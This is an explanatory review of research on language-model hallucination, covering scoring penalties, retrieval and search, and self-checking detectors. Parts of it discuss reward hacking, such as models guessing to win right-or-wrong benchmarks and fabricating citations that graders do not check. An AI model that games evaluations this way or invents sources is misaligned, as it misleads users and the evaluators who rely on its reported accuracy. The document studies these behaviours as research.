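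To estimate how common these questions are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors are on the birthdays that never appeared, and the model may well answer correctly about those that appeared once.

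The full bound has correction terms here too. With N training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ 364 − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

With no calibration gap, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with one million. Even with many more examples, the bound can't rise much above 18%, because the paper also describes a calibrated learner that errs on about 20% of questions. This learner memorises every birthday it saw and picks random dates for the rest.

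An earlier version of this result, by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, left out questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that the basic form of the 2024 bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, though a further assumption removes the problem. Kalai and colleagues say that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination and facts seen once in training.

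The theory explains some hallucinations much better than others. Published books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on publishers' sites, in reference lists and on authors' pages, so the rule about facts seen once predicts few invented references, but chatbots are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the theory, which gives only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it means the birthday argument doesn't account for invented references, the kind of hallucination that has caused the most trouble in court.

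The theorem also doesn't rule out solving the problem in post-training. If a model outputs "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text, δ is large and the bound no longer implies that the model must make errors. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that answers using a database and a calculator, abstains on everything else, and never hallucinates.

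### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong encourage guessing, as do training rewards that give no credit for "I don't know", because a model that doesn't know the answer can earn a point only by guessing. OpenAI gives the example of guessing "September 10" for an unknown birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses this way scores higher than one that abstains when unsure.

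Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards to find out how common this marking is. Nine give no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard academic questions). On the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

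Ten tests is a small sample, and some have little to do with stating facts. One checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas. But developers advertise their models with several of these tests. Google and OpenAI have both published results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but this doesn't fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answered every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

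### Making a wrong answer cost something

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, and subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstaining still scores zero. The average score for an answer with probability q of being right is then:

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (q − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model is more than t confident. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering pay from 67%.)

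Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT and GRE exams once used them, several Indian entrance exams have too, and Wei and colleagues suggested one for SimpleQA in 2024. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people a lift can carry. They also want the well-known tests to adopt penalties, because specialised hallucination tests get little attention.

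Their best example is the pair of small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong). Different penalties would give these scores per 100 questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
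| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 point or more, both models score below one that never answers. The table is a little unfair to both models, because neither was given instructions about penalties, and both might have abstained more if they had been.

### What models do when they are told the rules

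Kalai and colleagues later tested the effect of such instructions. They ran the same two models on SimpleQA again, first with the plain questions and then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. Their name for gpt-5-thinking-mini is GPT-5-mini:

| Share of all questions | GPT-5-mini, plain | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, plain | o4-mini, told to guess |
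|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

When one added instruction required GPT-5-mini to guess, it behaved almost exactly like o4-mini, which confirms that GPT-5-mini's lower hallucination rate came from abstaining. It attempted about 62 more of every 100 questions and got fewer than six of those right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

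The researchers then told four leading models that "I don't know" would earn half as much as a correct answer, which makes guessing worthwhile under the same conditions as a one-point penalty for errors. Under that penalty, every model scored higher with this instruction than on the plain questions. The average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, with smaller gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But the models still guessed far too often when told that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% as much as a correct answer, which corresponds to penalties of 3 and 9 points. All four scored below zero on the penalty scale and would have done better to abstain on every question.

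Kalai and colleagues also report that, once the rules were stated, their method of comparing two answers improved every model's score, even with no penalty. With no penalty, however, they replaced the abstention step with one that picked the better of the two answers, so the method that raised accuracy was different from the one that had lowered it. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to be careful when a question states the marking rules but otherwise keep guessing.

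### Is hallucination built into the architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation and argue that hallucination is unavoidable in the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer learns which words go together and has no separate access to the world, so in their view it cannot detect when a fact is missing. Because it must always produce a next word, it fills gaps in its training data with something plausible. They argue that rewards can change only its surface behaviour.

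Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's answers against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, it let no false answers through. But a filter that passes only confirmed answers will block false ones whatever caused them, so the experiment can't show whether incentives matter. They add that models kept producing false answers when prompting or training encouraged abstention. Such measures could fail to eliminate hallucination and still lower its rate a lot, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that better tests might lower it somewhat.

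The rest of the argument also has weak points. A model that must always produce a next word can produce the words "I don't know". Models also lack some facts, but Müller and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. Given one fabricated and one real citation from the model's answers to questions the classifier had not been trained on, it picked out the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so the signal may be specific to citations. The result also comes from one small model. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing inside a transformer separates fact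 from invention.

A second kind of argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from the theory of computation. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all cases. If a language model made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of the right answers to those cases would create a program that solved the problem, which is impossible. Every model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes on this task.

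The proof allows the model only two answers, yes and no. A model that could also abstain would leave some questions unanswered without stating anything false. A model that makes infinitely many mistakes could still have a low error rate, because there are infinitely many possible questions and the mistakes could be a tiny share of those people ask. Mohsin and colleagues list right-or-wrong marking among the causes of hallucination, so their theorems are compatible with the incentive account. The theorems do rule out a model that answers everything correctly.

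### Fake citations as a test of the incentive account

Naboulsi mainly asked whether invented citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it, so training might reward it. Naboulsi registered the predictions before collecting any answers, which prevents a researcher from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

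The study used 900 questions on American case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve open models answered them, covering three model families at four stages from pretraining to the end of post-training. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% for the final ones.

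The wording of the prompt mattered nearly as much. Averaged over the post-trained models, the share was 34% when the prompt just asked the question and 74% when it also requested at least two citations. Requesting a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so most of the rise came from the request for citations rather than the extra length.

These results fit the reward-hacking account, but the most specific prediction failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest. Fabrication rose about as steeply on the well-known ones. With three more models in the study, the rise on the obscure questions was, if anything, less steep.

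Two further details weaken the case that rewards cause the increase in fabrication. Most of the increase appeared after the first step of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. Pretrained models also seldom cite anything, so their low fabrication rate partly reflects a failure to do what the prompt asked. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because models could produce the same pattern simply by following the prompt more often after post-training. To settle the question, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

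Shi and colleagues rewarded "I don't know" on unanswerable maths problems, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. There is therefore good evidence that training rewards affect guessing, but considerably weaker evidence that they cause fake citations.

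### Has the scoring changed?

Some evaluations now penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience two months after the 2025 paper, and its main index subtracts a point for every wrong answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that does the same. Under this scoring, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a threshold that Kalai and colleagues consider too low for some uses but better than none.

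OpenAI's system cards list correct and wrong answers separately for SimpleQA, but the card for o3 and o4-mini already did so before the paper came out. Anyone who read both figures could see the problem, and OpenAI still released o4-mini. Google's November 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 used plain accuracy as its headline figure for SimpleQA, a practice the test's developers had tried to discourage.

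It is hard to say how far the change has spread, because no one has followed up on the count of ten tests. The version of the paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 uses the same ten tests, from leaderboards that the researchers consulted in June 2025.

People can also misread published error rates. The website Live in the Future calculated that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one by dividing its 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by its 57% accuracy. But those two percentages have different denominators, and the true ratio is about 0.65.

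If penalised scores strongly influenced developers, models released after AA-Omniscience should guess less. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, did, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed more than GPT-5.1 had. A company can also report a penalised score without having trained for it. Neither OpenAI's article nor either version of the paper attributes gpt-5-thinking-mini's caution to training on penalised tests. OpenAI did reward the larger version of that model for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, which is related but doesn't involve a test score.

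### An explanation from an interested party

Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, as the *Nature* version discloses. The company has an interest in this explanation because it shifts part of the blame for hallucination from the firms that train the models to the people who run leaderboards, and because the proposed scoring favours OpenAI's newer small model over its older one. That interest doesn't make the explanation wrong, and anyone can check the proofs and the public code for the experiments.

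But the paper's central claim is about what happens inside companies, and it supports that claim with reasoning but no company records. A test can influence a model if developers train on rewards that resemble the test or use its scores to choose between versions of the model. Experiments support the first kind of influence. The best evidence for the second would be a company's internal comparison of two versions, with its reason for releasing the one that guessed more. OpenAI could supply such evidence, but the paper contains none. OpenAI's own article is more cautious than its headline argument and states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

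The paper's main example is evidence against the idea that tests that reward guessing make hallucination persist. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored slightly lower than o4-mini on accuracy, so the pressure to guess didn't stop a company that wanted fewer errors. The model came out in August 2025, a month before the paper. OpenAI's researchers may have shared their ideas internally, but the paper's publication can't have caused the improvement.

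## How much does looking things up help, and where did the idea come from?

Letting a model look things up is one of the most effective known ways to reduce hallucination, and it can remove most of the errors on questions about little-known facts. Company researchers had worked out the main parts of this method before ChatGPT came out, so research after 2022 deserves only some of the credit. Search does little to stop models from citing a real page for something the page doesn't contain.

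### From documents to an answer

Suppose an airline wants its chatbot to answer from the airline's actual refund rules. With retrieval augmentation, this takes five steps:

1. Index. Software cuts the airline's documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Query. A customer asks about refunds after a death in the family, and the software converts the question into numbers in the same way.
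3. Ranking. The software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Many systems also match keywords, and some use a second model to reorder the best candidates.
4. Prompt. The software puts the top few passages into the model's prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
5. Answer. The model writes a reply and cites a passage for each statement.

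This turns a closed-book question into a grounded task. The model no longer needs to have memorised the refund rule, but it can still answer incorrectly if the ranking misses the right passage or the model misreads it.

A basic system of this kind retrieves once for every question, whether or not the model needs help. A model with a search tool writes its own queries. Software runs each query and adds the results to the prompt, and the model can then open a page, search again or answer. This helps with questions that have several parts, such as where the director of a prize-winning film was born, because the second search depends on the result of the first. But a model may not check a claim it is wrongly confident about, or may search only for pages that agree with its first guess.

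### Before ChatGPT

Researchers were building systems that searched Wikipedia and picked out an answer by 2017. The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a retriever to a model that writes text, and trained the two together. The index held 21 million passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long. In one version, the probability of an answer was:

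P(answer | question) = sum over passages of P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. If the model would answer correctly with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second, its overall probability of answering correctly is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A good passage therefore helps only in proportion to the weight the retriever gives it. Most current products skip this calculation and put all the chosen passages into one prompt.

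Lewis and colleagues' system answered 44.5% of a set of real Google queries correctly, compared with 36.6% for a model that had many times more parameters but couldn't look anything up. They also swapped the system's 2018 Wikipedia index for one from 2016, and its answers about who led each country changed to match. This is good evidence that the answers came from the documents rather than the model's memory. A year later, Shuster and colleagues reported that retrieval cut hallucinated replies in conversation by more than 60%.

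WebGPT, from December 2021, was much closer to today's chatbots. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to use a text browser to search Bing, follow links and save quotations to cite. It learned first from recordings of people doing the same task and then from people's judgements of its answers. On TruthfulQA, 54% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 21% for the best model in the original TruthfulQA study. The gap can't be attributed to search alone, because WebGPT also had extra training on human feedback. In early 2022, Google described LaMDA, a chatbot that could consult a search system, and DeepMind described GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotations from web pages.

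### The same model with and without search

Search can help a great deal on short questions. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking answers 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reaches 95.1% with web search, which is close to the highest possible score because a few of the test's questions are faulty. But SimpleQA is an especially favorable test for search, since every question has a short answer that its writers had found online.

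Longer answers give a more modest picture. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* are charts from the GPT-5 system card that show the share of claims containing an error. LongFact has two halves, one about broad concepts and one about particular people, places and things:

| Wrong claims, as a share of all claims | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing |
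|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies for both models, but only a quarter to two fifths of the errors in the two LongFact tests. This is probably because biographies are full of dates and places that a model may never have learned well, while broad concepts appear throughout the training text.

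The table also shows that search wasn't the main difference between the two models. On all three tests, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with it. Search also isn't necessary for a low error rate on the objects half of LongFact. The older, non-reasoning GPT-4o had a rate of only 1.1% there when offline, according to an article from *Nature* republished by Human Progress.

The browsing figures may make models look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the grader also checked claims on the web. If a popular page contains a mistake, a browsing model may repeat it, and the grader may find the same page and mark the claim true. Such mistakes are probably rare on well-documented topics.

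References are harder to get right. In the same *Nature* article, the researcher Akari Asai says that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or garbled 39% of its citations. That was about half GPT-4o's rate, but still far too high for a literature review.

### HalluHard, a test that search doesn't solve

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because search had made the older tests too easy. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

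In the first three subjects, an automatic judge picks out claims, looks for the cited source and reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both ways:

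| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (share of claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers (share of claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (share of claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (share of responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
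| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average mixes shares of claims with shares of responses, so the separate rows are more informative. Search helped a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines. Half of the research questions came from obscure papers with 5 to 30 citations. Search made no clear difference in two cases, legal questions for GPT-5.2 Thinking and programming for Opus 4.5. The rates there rose by two or three points, but differences that small could easily be chance with about 1,500 claims in one case and 600 responses in the other.

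The high rates without search shouldn't be read as the rates in ordinary use, because the test told models to cite sources they couldn't look up. Naboulsi's experiments showed that asking for citations strongly increases fabrication, so the instructions created part of the problem that search fixed. An unsupported claim may also be true. On about 120 claims about research papers, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of verdicts about references and 88% of verdicts about content.

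Neither model size nor reasoning made as much difference as search did for Opus. Going from the smallest GPT-5 model to the full-sized one cut the average rate from 85.1% to 71.8%, and switching on reasoning cut it further to 64.8%. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%). On the legal questions, though, reasoning effort could matter more than search. GPT-5.2's rate was 25.7% without search at its highest effort, compared with 35.6% with search at the default setting.

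In the three subjects with citations, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. The model's earlier replies are part of its input, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

### Real sources, invented details

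For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separate the two ways a claim can fail:

| Research questions, share of claims | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Claim not supported by its source | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Correct reference, unsupported claim | 45% | 23% | 47% | 46% |

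The last row is the total hallucination rate minus the share with a wrong reference. It hardly changed for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Search removed most of the model's wrong references, but the model was about as likely as before to cite a real paper for something the paper didn't support. This may be the worse kind of error for a reader, because checking that the paper exists doesn't catch it.

In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The test's developers required answers that don't change over time. Anyone who clicked the link would find a real paper on the right subject, and would have to read some of it to notice the mistake.

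Part of the explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from the links they found. They may often have had little more than a title and a summary, and filled in the rest. Claude also cited more encyclopedia-like pages, which it could read, while GPT more often cited research papers. If the main cause is that the models couldn't open papers, rather than that they can't read accurately, better tools should fix much of the problem.

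### When the search goes badly

Even a model that reads carefully can be misled by what it finds. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Its hardest set consists of questions chosen because leading non-reasoning models such as GPT-4.1 almost never answered them correctly. Because of this selection, the set doesn't measure how often searches go wrong in daily use, but it does show that a model with a search tool can still answer incorrectly.

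Models also use search less well than their scores suggest. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a 2026 study from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu that tested 11 models on questions meant to require long web searches. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of one set correctly without any tools. Search added little for several models because they already knew many of the answers.

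The researchers then left the search tool in place but removed every document that supported the right answer. All the models were less accurate than with no tool. MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6's from 25.5% to 2.3%. The Decoder's account doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so these figures don't show how often the models hallucinated. A model that replaces a right answer with a wrong one from an irrelevant page is hallucinating, but one that drops an answer and admits it can't confirm it is not.

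The search records are more direct evidence of poor searching. The models based more than half of their queries on their own ideas rather than on anything they had found, and this share rose to between 70% and 80% as a search went on. When a search turned up relevant evidence, the models used it less than a third of the time.

Deciding when to search is another weakness. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models often abstained on the invented ones but guessed about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure paper leaves just enough trace in training to prompt an answer. If so, models are least likely to search when searching would help most.

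### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first to pay for retrieval augmentation to prevent hallucination, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim with just over 200 legal questions, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. Lexis+ AI was the better product because it answered 65% of the questions accurately. The companies don't disclose enough about their systems to show how much of the improvement on GPT-4 came from retrieval.

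Some of the errors are specific to law. For example, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the tool described correctly but that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Ranking passages by similarity to the question doesn't prevent this kind of error, because an overruled judgment can be more similar to the question than the one that replaced it.

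A later experiment was more encouraging. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to work with the retrieval tool Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with no AI. Students with Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as those with no AI, while using o1-preview added some. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from Magesh and colleagues, and search helped much less on those than on questions about research or medicine. The hallucination rates in HalluHard and in Magesh and colleagues' study aren't comparable, because one counts answers and the other counts claims.

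### What can be traced from papers to products

People outside the companies can trace looking things up from early papers to products more easily than most other methods in this field. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. When OpenAI announced a browsing plugin for ChatGPT the next month, it named WebGPT, GopherCite, LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot as the work behind it. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had browsing on by default and that the company had trained GPT-5 to browse effectively.

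But all four of those systems came before ChatGPT, and the contributions of later papers are harder to find in products. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when to retrieve and to judge whether a passage supported its answer. Both are sensible responses to the failures above, but there is little public evidence that leading chatbots use this method. In March 2025, *Search-R1* described how to train a model to search by reinforcement learning. OpenAI had tried reinforcement learning on WebGPT in 2021, and had released Deep Research, a product trained in a similar way to Search-R1, a month before that paper.

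The later research probably contributed more by measuring what went wrong. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked four early products, including Bing's chatbot, and found that citations fully supported only about half of their sentences. Such a figure gives a company a target and its customers a reason to complain, but it doesn't prove that the company acted because of the paper.

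Search also can't explain much of the improvement on the tests that best measure it. AA-Omniscience gives models no search tool, so the fall in hallucination rate from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro must have come from something else. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 on ChatGPT prompts, both models could browse, so GPT-5 had no advantage from access to search, though it may have used search better. But closed-book tests don't measure the benefit to people who moved from the ChatGPT of 2022 to one with search.

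## Do methods that check an answer reduce hallucination?

Some methods use extra computation to check each answer but, unlike search, don't give the model facts it may never have learned. Software can ask the same question several times, have the model question its own draft, or check the model's internal numbers for signs of uncertainty. In experiments, these methods catch many of the errors that change from one attempt to the next, but they miss most of the falsehoods that a model repeats every time. Several of them only flag doubtful answers, so the hallucination rate falls only if something then corrects or withholds those answers.

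### Taking a vote

Software usually picks each of a model's next tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Self-consistency makes use of this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, described the method eight months before ChatGPT came out:

1. The model reasons step by step to an answer.
2. Software repeats this, 40 times in the main experiments, and the random choices lead to different chains of reasoning.
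3. The software ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

One test question was whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered yes when it always chose the most probable token. The correct answer is no, because Albany, New York is larger. Sampled chains of reasoning reached that answer, but their population figures were slightly wrong. Voting counts only final answers, so it can select a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it contains false statements.

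Voting among repeated answers raised PaLM's accuracy on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that PaLM answered without source documents, accuracy rose only from 28.9% to 33.8%. Voting probably helps more with maths because arithmetic slips are partly random and many routes lead to the right number. It helps less with general-knowledge questions when the model lacks the fact it needs, since asking again doesn't supply it.

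The vote helps only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. A vote among five samples is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to 32%.

Self-consistency also never abstains. But Wang and colleagues noticed that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. Later detection methods use agreement in the same way, and in an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a model abstained whenever its two answers disagreed.

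### Questioning a draft

Chain-of-Verification has a model look for factual errors in its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a question that ChatGPT got wrong:

1. Draft. Asked for politicians born in New York, the model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
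2. Plan. It writes checking questions, such as where Clinton was born.
3. Check. It answers them, giving Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. Revise. It writes a new list without those two.

Checking an answer can reduce hallucination because a model often answers a direct question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer text. When Meta's Llama 65B listed people with a given profession and birthplace, about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Yes-or-no questions worked less well because models tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained.

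The results below are for Llama 65B, a model from early 2023, with the best version of the method for each task:

| | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Lists: wrong names per list | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Lists: right names per list | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Biographies: supported claims, as a share of all claims | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Biographies: claims per biography | 16.6 | 12.3 |

Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough count of claims per biography. Unsupported claims fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported ones fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. For most readers, the drop in unsupported claims outweighs the loss of supported ones. The lists lost about a third of their correct names, though they had few to begin with. On a third task, short questions with several answers each, checking raised the share of given answers that were correct from 40% to 50%, and the share of correct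 answers that the model found from 38% to 46%.

Chain-of-Verification changes the answer the user reads, which a detector does not, so these are real reductions in hallucination. However, the model tested was wrong very often, and a newer model has fewer easy errors to remove.

The method also relies on the model that made the mistake to find it. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without outside data, the method may confirm a wrong answer. In the 2023 experiments, Perplexity's search-based product still did better than Llama on very rare facts, where Llama had little to check its answers against.

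### Comparing a passage with other versions of it

Voting requires short answers that software can count. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to whole passages. A model that has learned a lot about Lionel Messi will call him a footballer in every biography it writes, but if it has learned nothing about a certain John Smith, it may call him a carpenter in one version and a lawyer in the next.

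SelfCheckGPT therefore generates 20 more passages from the same prompt. In its most accurate form, a language model then reads each sentence of the original beside each of the 20 and answers whether the new passage supports it:

suspicion score of a sentence = passages that don't support it ÷ all the other passages

A sentence scores 0.75 if 15 of the 20 passages fail to support it. The method needs only the model's text, so outsiders can use it without seeing the model's internal probabilities.

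To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia. People checked all 1,908 sentences and judged 73% to be at least partly false. The researchers used each method to rank the sentences from most to least likely to be false. They scored each ranking by the share of sentences above a cut-off that were false, averaged over all cut-offs. SelfCheckGPT scored 93%, compared with 73% for a random ranking. GPT-3's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, scored 88%.

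### Measuring disagreement in meaning

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning, so a program that compares only the wording would see disagreement where there is none. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the measure, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed and tested it further. The steps are:

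1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Software calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

In the simpler version, p is the share of the answers that fall in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers say G12C, three say G12D and one names something else. The semantic entropy is then

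−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

in units called nats, which come from using natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, p is 1 and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.3.

The original experiments covered 30 combinations of models and question sets. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the questions included trivia, biology, real Google queries and school maths. The researchers scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer is true.

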